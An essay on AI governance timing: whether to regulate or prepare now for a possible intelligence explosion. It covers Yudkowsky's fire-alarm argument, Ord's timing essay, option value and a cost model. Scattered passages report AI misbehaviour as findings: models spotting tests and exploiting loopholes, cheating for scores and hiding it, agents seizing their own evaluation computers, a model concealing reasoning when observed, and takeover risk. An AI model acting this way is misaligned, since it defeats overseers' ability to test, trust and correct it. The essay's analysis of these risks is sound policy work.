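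A useless rule does limited damage if it expires after a year, so the case for waiting is weaker for measures that are easy to reverse than for ones that could become entrenched.

Waiting also helps only if the evidence gets clearer, and in one respect it has become less clear. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. A dangerous ability could therefore go undetected before release. Process regulation doesn't necessarily solve this, because a company could report thoroughly and honestly on tests that its model had identified as tests. Early evidence of an intelligence explosion may also be ambiguous, because in the growth model a self-sustaining acceleration looks much like a harmless one at first.

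### What acting too early would cost

Rules written now may target the wrong systems. Many proposed rules apply to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. This threshold is easy to check, but according to Bengio and colleagues, improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model compute for longer before it answers. A law that counted only the compute used in initial training would miss more and more of what makes a model capable. Casper and colleagues accept that compute is a poor proxy for risk, but defend it as perhaps the only workable one until governments can evaluate systems themselves.

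Regulation can entrench large companies, which can spread the cost of compliance over far more revenue than new ones can. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's adviser on AI, said the call smacked of "regulatory capture", with early leaders using rules to hold back newer rivals, The Straits Times reports. Trump made nearly the opposite complaint, that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies asking for it. Sacks's worry is more plausible, particularly about an agreement among the leading companies. Amodei has asked for a limited exemption from antitrust law so that companies can cooperate, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ κόντρα στην έκκληση των ηγετών τεχνολογίας για επιβράδυνση της AI*.

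**Lost benefits.** An essay in Persuasion opposing a proposed treaty to ban superintelligence argues that the AI that could design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against all such viruses. Hampering AI development could take away tools people need against pandemics, climate change or an asteroid. This is a serious objection to a long ban but a much weaker one to testing and monitoring. The essay itself says building the independent expertise to test and approve powerful systems should be a priority.

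People who raise an alarm too early may lose credibility and find that nobody listens the next time. Amodei warned on 12 September 2026 that within six to twelve months, AI could be capable of coordinating swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. If no such attack has happened by September 2027, his opponents will use the warning against him, even though he was describing what AI could do, not predicting an attack. A warning that succeeds can damage credibility just as much. If governments impose a pause and no intelligence explosion follows, one side will say the pause worked and the other will say it was never necessary, and the pause will have removed the evidence that could settle the dispute.

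The first three drawbacks are largest for binding limits on development, but predicting a specific date can damage the forecaster's credibility even if it leads to no law.

### "Not yet" and "never"

The tobacco comparison fits the politics of 2026 only loosely. Tobacco companies asked for more research while others asked for regulation. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported a slowdown, but the American government refused. Jensen Huang of Nvidia fits the older pattern better, since his company sells chips to all three companies and he dismisses the risks as overblown.

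Trump wrote on social media that "whoever wins AI, wins", and he called the companies' concerns a hoax. He said all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). On 29 September, he promised never to stifle the technology's growth. Congress was divided and had passed nothing. House Speaker Mike Johnson criticised the idea that Congress should act, according to Reporter.gr.

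Some people who oppose limits on AI now would accept them later, and others would not. The table shows what each would wait for and what they would accept in the meantime. Trump and Sacks spoke in September 2026, and several of the others took their positions earlier.

| Who | What they would wait for | What they accept meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Details of AIs that could do serious harm | A few people tracking the problem |
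| Bommasani and co-authors | Strong evidence of risk, before highly committal rules | Testing, disclosure, monitoring |
| Casado | An understanding of AI's marginal risk | Existing regulation |
| Persuasion | Harms, to be dealt with as they emerge | Government standards and independent testing |
| Sacks | No stated condition | Companies slowing down by choice |
| Trump | Nothing, on his stated view | Existing legal powers, and a channel with China for AI incidents |

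Sacks told companies that if their unreleased models frightened them, they should slow down and stop pretending to need permission. Amodei answers that one company acting alone isn't enough. His argument depends on the same competition that Hanson relies on for safety, because a developer that stops may lose its place to a competitor that continues.

Trump's position is the closest to "never", but he says the government already has enormous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and he agreed to the channel with China. Both are ways of responding to incidents, which is close to Hanson's idea of handling problems as they appear. But his main reason for refusing to slow down is the race. The Korea Times quotes him as saying there would be no "second place". Evidence that an intelligence explosion was near would strengthen that reason, because it would raise the value of winning. To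 change his mind, the evidence would have to show that the winner might not be able to control what it had built.

Waiting for clearer evidence can also become waiting indefinitely if nobody says what evidence would be enough. Someone who had asked for clearer evidence in September could call METR's report sufficient in November, or could just as easily cite its wide range of estimates as a reason to wait for the next report.

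## What is the case for doing the groundwork early?

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argues that no sign short of a working AGI would convince everyone that it was time to act, so people who waited for such a sign would start too late to help much. The argument doesn't depend on AGI arriving soon. Yudkowsky thought that nobody knew how far away AGI was, and that most people still wouldn't know shortly before it arrived.

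Other arguments for starting early concern work that money can't hurry and choices that may not stay open.

### Would anyone recognise the signal?

In 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent responded. In five of the eight groups of three, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. Of the students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care, only 10 per cent responded.

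Yudkowsky argues that people in a group can fail to react to smoke because nobody wants to look panicky. Each person tries to look calm while checking how the others react, and sees only calm faces. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it lets people leave without looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

He gave several reasons to think AI would come without an alarm. Even the people who build a technology can misjudge whether or when it will work. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. Everyone else knows less than the leading team, and experts tend to judge how much work remains by how hard it feels with their current tools.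 And whenever a machine passes a supposed milestone, people can conclude that the task was easier than they had thought, as many did with chess.

The Wright and Fermi examples suffer from selection bias, because people rarely retell the story of an expert who said "fifty years" and was right. Yudkowsky accepts that such experts existed. He argues that not seeing how to do something feels the same whether it is two years away or fifty, so an expert's doubts are only weak evidence about when it will happen.

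He also asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had just agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. Someone with a good model of AI progress over several decades should find it easy to predict the next two years, so he concluded that most such confidence didn't come from a model.

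Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, replied that real fire alarms don't work this way either. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people in groups stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. Grace thinks fear of embarrassment slows people's response to danger but doesn't prevent it. Concern usually builds as evidence accumulates and a few people risk looking silly. Concern about recombinant DNA, for example, started with a few scientists and grew until the field held its Asilomar conference, though other scientists objected to the end. Several countries banned CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, after a 1976 report from the US National Academy of Sciences, but smaller groups were probably already worried and investigating.

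In the discussion of Grace's essay *Beyond fire alarms*, a reader replied that natural alarms may well be rare, and that this is the problem, because without them nothing makes it common knowledge that people should act. This is fair, but the DNA and ozone cases suggest that people can sometimes act without common knowledge. It is less clear whether they can act fast enough, and Grace herself says it isn't obvious that the usual process is up to the challenge of AI.

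The events of 2026 fit parts of both accounts. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk all called for a slowdown. This looks more like Grace's gradual escalation than Yudkowsky's prediction that heads of major AI research groups would still be dismissing the danger near the end.

There is still no agreed signal, however. The same article reports that some people saw the warnings as marketing, and that Aidan Gomez, who founded the smaller AI company Cohere, asked whether a few dominant companies should get to set the world's safety standards. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* points out that people once proposed Go, the Turing test and making art as signs that AGI was imminent. AI has since passed these tests, but most people haven't drawn that conclusion. Even after METR's report on Anthropic,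 people who were already worried disagreed about how far to move their predicted dates. In *AI #194*, Zvi Mowshowitz told readers to prepare both for a crazy 2027 and for a mostly normal 2029.

Grace points out that people build fire alarms. They install the detector and decide what everyone will do when it rings, at a time when planning doesn't make anyone look frightened. So even people who want to wait for a signal have a reason to do some work beforehand. Yudkowsky complained that nobody had described an AGI alarm, shown how much time would remain after it rang, and listed the projects that should start only then. If-then commitments are an attempt to do this.

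He suggested that people who plan to work on the problem later spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best scheme they can for aligning AGI, and publish it even if it isn't good enough. He had noticed that people who planned to donate to his institute "next year" were quite often still planning to do so a year later.

### Early work is badly aimed, but it can build a field

Even if no signal will come, work done decades too early may go to waste. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) tried to weigh these two considerations for people who want to reduce the risk of human extinction and similar disasters. He called the main reason to delay "nearsightedness". Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may find that another risk mattered more, that regulation would have done more good, or that ordinary AI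 researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. This is close to Hanson's case for waiting.

Ord then gives four reasons why some work is worth more if people do it early.

- **Course setting.** If a field is heading in the wrong direction, it wastes less effort if someone corrects it sooner.
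- **Self-improvement.** A researcher who learns a skill early, or an organisation that becomes more efficient, benefits for longer.
- **Growth.** An hour spent attracting people to a field could lead to a hundred hours of work later.
- **Serial depth.** Some work has stages that people must finish in order, as a builder can't start the tenth floor before the ninth.

The growth argument depends on how fast the field grows. Ord expects ordinary investments to buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, but he thinks a new movement might grow at double-digit rates for a while. At 15 per cent a year, a field would double in five years and become about 33 times as large in twenty-five. Growth would slow once the field had reached most of the people likely to join, and Ord warns that fast growth can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

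One argument for starting early is serial depth, which means that some work has stages that must be done in order. If a research programme has five such stages and each takes at least two years, it will take at least ten years, however large its budget. But Ord was least sure of this factor. The examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most, which would not justify starting decades ahead.

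Automated research would shorten some stages and not others. AI systems might do two years of mathematics in a week, but legislatures would still have to debate laws, and inspectors would still need experience with real inspections. The need to do some work in sequence is therefore a better argument for building institutions early than for solving technical problems early, at least if people can trust AI with the technical problems.

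Ord concluded that people should first focus on finding the right direction and building flexible resources, such as money, influence and supporters, and leave most direct research until later. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is real or gives the subject enough academic standing to attract others. His advice assumed there was plenty of time. In the survey he cited, the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median date among the most prominent AI researchers was 2050.

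### Insurance against an early date

After writing the essay, Ord added an argument for doing some direct research early, which he had heard from the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. It assumes that we are uncertain when the risk will arrive, that each additional year of work helps less than the one before, and that more people will work on the problem over time. If AI arrives early, few people will have worked on its risks by then, so each of them will have mattered more.

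Suppose a field starts with 100 researchers and doubles in size every five years. It will have done about 720 researcher-years of work if AI arrives in five years, and about 45,000 if AI arrives in thirty. If each doubling of that total reduces the risk by the same amount, one extra researcher-year reduces the risk 63 times as much if AI arrives in five years as it does if AI arrives in thirty.

A funder could pay for a year of research today or in twenty years. The later research would be useless if AI arrives in five years. If AI arrives in thirty, we can count today's research as worth only a tenth as much as the later research, to allow for the nearsightedness Ord describes. Even so, funding the research today does more good if the probability of AI arriving in five years is above about 1.4 per cent.

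That figure assumes that today's research is well aimed if AI is only five years away. If that research is worth only a tenth as much in that case too, the probability has to exceed 12.5 per cent. The figure also depends on the field growing. If the number of researchers stayed constant, the factor of 63 would fall to 6. The example also leaves out recruitment, which Ord thought might be worth ten times as much as direct research. So the argument supports putting some effort, but not necessarily all of it, into preparing for early dates.

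Scott Alexander made a related case in *No Time Like The Present For AI Safety Work*, a 2015 essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. He argued that people could work on some problems without knowing how the eventual machines would be designed, because the problems concern what a machine is trying to achieve. One was wireheading, where a system takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing the task. Another was strange behaviour caused by following a decision rule too literally, such as letting a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweigh everything else. The third was the "evil genie" problem, where a machine does what its owner asked for but not what its owner meant. If Alexander was right, the difficulty of foreseeing what future machines will be like is a weaker reason to put off work on such problems.

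### Which problems can wait for better AI?

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that other problems besides AI alignment need early work. People who expect superintelligence sometimes argue that only alignment does, because a badly misaligned superintelligence will take over and no other problem will matter, while people can ask an aligned one to solve the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI that can accelerate research could bring about a century of technological progress in a few years. People would then face hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, about new weapons, the concentration of power, the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space.

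Their test for what can wait has three parts. The first is whether the problem arises before there is an aligned superintelligence to help with it. New biological weapons are a clear example, because an AI far short of superintelligence could help somebody design one. People may therefore need defences before there is a superintelligence to design the best ones.

The second part is whether the chance to act will disappear early, even if the problem comes later. One example is the risk that whoever controls superintelligence uses it to seize power. If five equally matched companies are competing, each has a four in five chance of losing, so each has a good reason to support rules that protect the losers. Once one of them has won, it no longer has that reason. It may never ask which rules would be best, even if a superintelligence aligned with it could answer.

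The third part concerns when and how people will use AI's help. A government can't benefit from an AI's good advice if it doesn't trust the AI or can't lawfully consult it. Some early work can therefore ensure that officials get access to capable AI in time and know how to check its advice.

Decisions about how to divide resources around distant stars, by contrast, can probably wait. Nobody is likely to reach them before superintelligence exists, and the better advice available then would help a lot. But if the first to arrive could keep everything, countries would want to race for them, and any rules against racing would have to come early. Many problems are likely to split this way, into a detailed question that can wait and a smaller, more urgent one about who gets to decide.

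The view that MacAskill and Moorhouse reject is still a reasonable way to set priorities. If alignment fails, the work on everything else may not matter. Limited foresight is also a bigger problem for speculative challenges such as governing space than for biological weapons, which governments already know something about.

### Slowing down now to be able to stop later

Paul Christiano makes the most urgent case for early groundwork. He leads the Alignment Research Center and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until this year. In the text of his three Hinton Lectures, given in November 2026 and published by Christiano and Wiblin, he puts the chance of an AI takeover at around 50-50 if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He stresses that any such figure is a subjective opinion and that nobody has a model that could produce one.

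Paul Christiano argues most clearly for slowing down in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

1. On the current path, there is perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year.
2. In a rapid intelligence explosion, developers will quite likely lose control of what they are building at some point, so they will need to slow down.
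3. Slowing down at that point will be very costly. AI companies' security is too weak, so if a company holds a system back for safety reasons, someone may well steal it, or the techniques for building it.
4. Companies' methods for assessing risk are probably too immature to tell them when things are going wrong.
5. They should therefore slow down now and use the time to improve their security, risk assessment and governance.

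The argument depends mostly on the third step. A pause only works if the dangerous system stays where it is, and good security takes time to build. A company that finds it hard to stop today would also find it much harder once research speeds up, because it would give up more progress in the same amount of time. If it stopped alone for three months, it would give up six months of progress at the old rate if research were twice as fast, and three years if research were twelve times as fast.

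On the other hand, a month's pause might achieve more later, when researchers could study the dangerous systems themselves and get help from better AI. This objection, an example of what Ord calls nearsightedness, is a good one against pausing now for alignment research, which depends heavily on what the systems are like. It is weaker against pausing for security, because a company can protect its computers without knowing exactly what will be on them. An early pause also has a drawback if chip factories keep running, since developers would resume with more compute and might then move faster than before.

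*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a July letter signed by 1,224 employees of leading AI companies, asks for less than Christiano does. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing AI development, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The letter shows that people can agree on groundwork while disagreeing about whether the time to act has come, though a company gives up very little by endorsing a letter.

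The view of Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, is closer to Christiano's. In an interview with Reed, he said that fewer than ten people would have to agree for a slowdown to happen, mostly heads of AI companies and of a few countries. But he added that the company heads don't want to do anything that requires acting alone.

### What became of the early research?

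In 2017, Yudkowsky cited three research agendas from 2014 to 2016 as proof that people could already do useful work on AI safety. Language models were still barely coherent in 2019, so we can use these agendas and Alexander's essay to judge whether groundwork stays useful when the people doing it don't know what the technology will look like.

| Idea | Early source | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
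| Training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour | Christiano and others, 2017 | Helped make modern chatbots possible |
| Reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) | Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016 | A central worry about how companies train models |
| Supervising work that people can't easily check | Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016 | More pressing as AI does more of the research |
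| Wireheading | Alexander, 2015, and earlier writers | Close to behaviour seen in tests |
| The evil genie | Alexander, 2015, and earlier writers | Models usually understand what people mean, but don't always act on it |
| Decision theory for idealised agents | Soares and Fallenstein, 2014 | Little visible role in companies' safety work |

The first row is the clearest success. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to behave in ways people prefer. Christiano helped invent it at OpenAI, and developers later used it to turn language models into usable assistants.

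The 2016 agenda also remains relevant. Christiano now says that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that when developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to hide it better. In the incident at Hugging Face, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their own evaluation, which is close to wireheading. On supervision, BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's prediction that large parts of AI development will soon be extremely hard for humans to follow, so people will have to rely on AI to review other AI.

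The worry that an AI would follow instructions too literally, like an evil genie, has held up less well. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* argued in the days of GPT-4 that alignment would probably be somewhat easy. Barnett had spent dozens of hours testing the model and found it more law-abiding, thoughtful and ethical than a large fraction of humans, even in unusual thought experiments. A system like that understands that a request to cure cancer excludes killing the patients. But Barnett was testing what a model says in conversation. The cheating that Christiano describes happens when models work towards a score, and a model can know what its developers want and still do something else.

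The decision-theory work has had the least visible effect. Yudkowsky's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concluded in 2020 that its main technical programme had made too little progress, and by 2024 it was prioritising policy and public communication. So far the decision-theory work looks like the waste Ord warned about, though some of its ideas may yet prove useful for more capable systems.

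Ideas tested on actual learning systems seem to have lasted better than mathematics about idealised ones. That suggests working a few years ahead of the technology, which fits Ord's doubts about starting decades early. The general picture of the risk has lasted too. Mowshowitz remarks that the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to one he might have described in 2016, except for the timing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who has held a view for ten years tends to interpret new events in its terms.

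Even the successes don't show that starting early made much difference. Engineers who watched their models cheat would have noticed the problem without a paper from 2016, and a company that wanted a helpful chatbot might well have invented human feedback. The people may have mattered more than the papers, which would fit Ord's argument about growth. Amodei went on to run Anthropic, and Christiano and Irving took senior jobs at government institutes that test AI.

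The same careers show how groundwork can backfire. Human feedback made AI more controllable but also much easier to sell, and Anthropic is now one of the companies in the race. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the argument that a lack of evidence is a reason to regulate sooner, supported a pause in AI development in an interview with Shapira, and went as far as wanting to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. Work on better security and measurement is less open to this objection, because it does little to make a model more attractive to customers.

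## Does the answer on timing change what should be done now?

On 27 November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil. Erdil, who is now at Google DeepMind, did the work that underlies most estimates of the returns to research. The two agreed more than Patel had expected. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he says they disagree mainly about how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. He puts Erdil's estimate at around 20 per cent and Kokotajlo's above 50.

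Erdil and Kokotajlo forecast slightly different events. Erdil gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance of a software-only singularity within three years, or by late 2029, by which he meant perhaps ten years of progress in six months on a fixed pool of chips. Kokotajlo said that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. Putting the chance that automation happens and leads to an explosion above 50 per cent requires a good deal of confidence in both steps. For example, a 75 per cent chance of automation by the end of 2028 and a 70 per cent chance that it leads to an explosion give about 52 per cent.

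Erdil has moved some way towards Kokotajlo. According to the episode description for Patel's 2025 interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, reproduced in *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, they didn't find an intelligence explosion plausible. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is now 2040.

According to Patel, both men think civilisation needs a plan that makes sense whichever of them is right. Both also want the United States to stop antagonising China if superintelligence is going to require a global treaty. But they disagree about pausing AI development, which Erdil thinks it is too early to do, although Patel says they don't consider the difference in their probabilities huge.

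### What a delay is worth

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out what people gain by putting off a decision they can't reverse. Economists call this gain option value. Arrow and Fisher were writing about developing wild land.

Suppose a government can dam a valley. With invented numbers, the dam is worth 10 if the valley is ordinary but does a net 8 of damage if the valley contains something irreplaceable, and the two cases are equally likely. Building now is worth 1 on average, so it looks worthwhile. But if a survey next year will settle the question, the government can wait and build only if the valley is ordinary. Waiting is worth 5 on average, minus the value of the electricity lost during the year.

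Waiting is worth most when information is coming and a mistake would be permanent. If no survey is coming, the government learns nothing by waiting and only loses the electricity. If it could remove the dam later and restore the valley, so that the total loss from a mistake was 1 instead of 8, building now would be worth 4.5, and the advantage of waiting would fall from 4 to 0.5.

One argument for holding off on AI policy is that policy can be hard to reverse. A strict law can create agencies and companies that depend on it, and a country that gives up its lead may not get it back. Kokotajlo would say that the irreversible step is building superintelligence. He expects people to lose control to misaligned AIs within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially, and nobody could undo that. Since acting and waiting could both have irreversible effects, the advice to keep options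 open doesn't help until someone has said which options each choice would close.

The two kinds of loss are rarely equal, though. A legislature can repeal a bad law, though doing so takes time and effort, whereas people who had lost control of much more capable AIs might never regain it. That favours caution about building such AIs, but only in proportion to how likely people are to lose control. If that is unlikely enough, the risk of it can matter less than the harm from a bad law.

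When Patel asked both guests what they expected in 2027, Kokotajlo said superintelligence. Erdil said AIs that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. By the end of 2027, it should be much clearer which of them has the better model of AI progress, and that is a real reason to postpone an expensive measure for a year. But if Kokotajlo is right, the best evidence for his view will arrive at the same time as the superintelligence he wants to prevent.

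Groundwork mostly creates options for later. July's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, signed by employees of AI companies, says that society "may need the option to buy time" and that the tools for deliberately pacing progress across the industry don't exist yet. Until someone builds them, a coordinated slowdown isn't available, so waiting doesn't preserve that option.

### A small model

We can put these considerations into a formula. Suppose that a government is deciding whether to prepare now or to wait for a warning.

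- p is the chance of an intelligence explosion in the period it is considering.
- L is the loss if an explosion comes and nobody has prepared.
- c is the cost of preparing.
- e is the share of the loss that early preparation averts.
- q is the chance of a usable warning, if an explosion is coming.
- e′ is the share of the loss that preparation averts if it starts only after the warning.

A government that prepares now pays c for certain and still suffers whatever preparation can't avert, so its expected cost is c + pL(1 − e). A government that waits pays c only if a warning comes, which has probability pq. Its expected cost is pqc + pL(1 − qe′). Preparing now is therefore better when

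c(1 − pq) < pL(e − qe′)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that L is 100, so that costs are percentages of the loss. Early preparation averts 30 per cent of the loss (e = 0.3), late preparation averts 20 per cent (e′ = 0.2), and the chance of a usable warning is 50 per cent (q = 0.5). If p is 0.2, about Erdil's figure, preparing now is worthwhile as long as it costs less than 4.4. If p is 0.5, closer to Kokotajlo's, the limit is 13.3.

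Kokotajlo and Erdil should both take a measure that costs 3, and neither should take one that costs 20. At a cost of 10, Kokotajlo should act now and Erdil should wait. This roughly matches their discussion, if a plan has a low cost and a pause has a high one. The difference between them isn't huge in the sense that it doesn't change the decision on low-cost measures, and Erdil would have to raise his probability only to 40 per cent before he should also take a measure that costs 10.

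The next table changes the assumptions about warning and late work. Each figure is the most that preparing now is worth.

| Chance of a usable warning | Late work compared with early work | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 6 | 15 |
| 50% | Two thirds as good | 4.4 | 13.3 |
| 50% | Just as good | 3.3 | 10 |
| Certain | Two thirds as good | 2.5 | 10 |
| Certain | Just as good | 0 | 0 |

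In the last row, a government is sure to get a warning and can do the work equally well afterwards, so it should save its money until the warning comes, however likely an explosion is. In every other row, raising p from 0.2 to 0.5 makes preparation worth between two and a half and four times as much. A higher chance of an explosion therefore justifies more expensive measures, but whether waiting is safe depends on whether people will get a warning and what they can still do after it.

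Hanson's case for waiting is close to the last row of the table. He expects people to see problems as they develop and to understand them better by then. Someone who accepts this can think an explosion is likely and still see no hurry. Anyone who doesn't should want cheap preparation, even at odds as low as Erdil's.

The formula leaves out false alarms. If the warning also appears in a quarter of cases where no explosion is coming, a government that waits for it will sometimes pay for preparations it doesn't need. At p = 0.2, counting these false alarms raises the limit for preparing now from 4.4 to 5.7. An ambiguous warning therefore makes waiting less attractive, though people often give ambiguous evidence as their reason to wait.

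The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. Kokotajlo and Erdil had another major disagreement, about how well AIs that vastly outnumber and outthink people would treat them, and how much we can learn about that from current AIs, which seem mostly nice. Someone who expects AIs to treat people fairly well might set L at 50, which makes preparation worth at most 2.2 at p = 0.2. Two people who agree on the date of an explosion could therefore still differ by a factor of two on how much to spend.

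The relevant forecast period also depends on how long a measure takes to put in place. If a company can adopt security rules in a year, it can choose to adopt them now or next year, so what matters is roughly the chance of an explosion in the meantime. Deciding when to start an international inspection system that takes ten years to build requires a ten-year forecast. Erdil's 10 to 20 per cent covers only three years, and his median for full automation is fourteen years away, so his odds over a decade are presumably higher. Someone with late timelines may have good reason to start the slowest work now and leave the quick work for later.

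### How good would the warning be?

Most of the hope for waiting depends on q being high, and people who favour waiting don't always say that they are assuming this. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, did say so in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* He expects people to use better AI to build up defences as they meet stronger versions of each problem. The reply he got was that misaligned AIs might coordinate, so that some couldn't be relied on to keep the rest in check. Narayanan agreed that he was assuming a clear warning sign would come before it was too late. If none came, he thought the most likely explanation would be that people hadn't been doing enough.

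That last remark suggests that governments can raise q, so people who want to wait may still have reason to spend money on preparation now. Under the formula, someone who puts p at 0.2 and faces a measure that costs 10 should wait. But suppose some cheap groundwork, such as better monitoring and a plan that officials have rehearsed, would raise the chance of a usable warning from 50 to 70 per cent, and the share of the loss that late work averts from 20 to 30 per cent. It would be worth paying up to 1.8 for this groundwork, nearly a fifth of the price of the measure.

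A sign is usable only if somebody detects it, the people in charge believe it, and they can act before it's too late. If each of these has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, q is about 51 per cent.

Recent experience doesn't suggest that all three are so likely. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes researchers' tests of OpenAI's model Astra. The model could tell it was being tested about half the time, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't establish whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. This shows how a company under pressure may respond when testers can't tell whether a model is safe, and an early warning of an explosion could well take that form. The testers hadn't found that Astra was dangerous, though, so this wasn't a missed sign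 of an explosion.

OpenAI had also paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests, so companies do sometimes respond. Rodriguez argues that competition keeps them from responding reliably. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

The other number that matters is e′, how much people could still do after the warning, and it varies greatly between kinds of work. Computer security may be the clearest case where late work is much worse, because of the risk of theft that Christiano describes in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). If companies hadn't secured their models before an explosion began, a warning during it would be perfectly clear but almost useless. For research that needs access to the dangerous systems, late work may be better than early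 work. If so, e′ is larger than e, and waiting can be right even when the warning is far from certain.

### Does slowing down only buy a few years?

Noah Smith argues that halving the pace of progress would only delay an explosion by two to five years, and that nobody could do much with the time. If he is right, e is close to zero in the model, and preparation isn't worthwhile at any odds, whether Kokotajlo's 50 per cent or Erdil's 20.

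But doing nothing is clearly right only if e is very close to zero. With p at 0.5 and L at 100, a measure that averts just 2 per cent of the loss is worth 1. Smith grants that the people he is arguing with see an explosion as a catastrophe, and for them 1 per cent of L is an enormous sum. He would have to show that a few extra years achieve nothing, and his joke that people could spend them trying new restaurants doesn't show that. Halving the pace doubles the time remaining, so if two years are left, companies get four to secure their models and learn to test them. Whether that would be enough is an open question, and the answer depends on particular kinds of work that Smith doesn't examine.

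Smith has a stronger case when he doubts that alignment research could keep up with an explosion, although he says in Noahpinion that a slower pace might let it catch up if progress were steady. Christiano isn't much more hopeful. He told Patel that no single approach today has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and that the current plan is to hope AIs find the solution during the explosion. Smith concludes that the debate about slowing down is not very useful, while Christiano concludes that the companies should slow down before they reach an explosion.

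Smith's estimate of the delay also assumes that all progress runs at half speed until the explosion starts, and that the explosion itself is not slowed. A government could instead try to limit the speed of the feedback loop. In Erdil's example, ten years of progress happen in six months, twenty times the normal pace. If a rule held automated research to twice the normal pace, the same progress would take five years. The extra four and a half years would be more valuable than the same number of years today, at least for alignment, because the most capable systems would already exist and researchers could study them.

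There is some political interest in such a rule. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 462* reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, is considering a special legislative session on his recent AI recommendations. The blog's author is most excited about a cap on the speed of automated research, which the recommendations so far list only as a vague possible future action. Someone would have to define the speed of research and measure it inside companies, which METR found hard to do even with eleven weeks of access. A cap in one state would also do little about research done elsewhere.

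Kokotajlo's team has described a much longer delay in the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox summarise in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In it, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. AI keeps advancing until the mid-2030s, when developers pause at AI that is better than top human experts. The pause can go on indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Countries limit economic growth to one doubling a year by capping and trading computing power, and only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37.

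That is a twelve-year delay from 2028, more than twice the longest Smith considers. The deal also avoids the complete halt that he claims is the only way to prevent an explosion, because it stops AI short of the threshold while letting people use what they have. But a plan shows only that a long delay is conceivable. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that *AI 2027* was his team's best guess at what would happen, whereas *Plan A* describes what they think should happen. He expects that "we are not going to solve these problems in time", as quoted by Rodriguez and Cox.

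The strength of Smith's objection depends on politics. He believes that people could slow AI development if they were scared enough, but not halt it. *Plan A* needs the United States and China to agree, verify each other's compliance and keep the deal going for over a decade while AI makes both rich. That seems unlikely under present governments. But it isn't a reason to skip the groundwork, because two governments that became scared in 2028 would need ways to verify a deal, and would have to start from whatever existed by then.

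Smith's second point in Noahpinion works against his first. He doubts that an explosion would be more dangerous than the rapid progress already happening, or even distinguishable from it. He points out that nobody counts AI's three-year rise in mathematics as an explosion, and at this rate he expects AI to become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years anyway.

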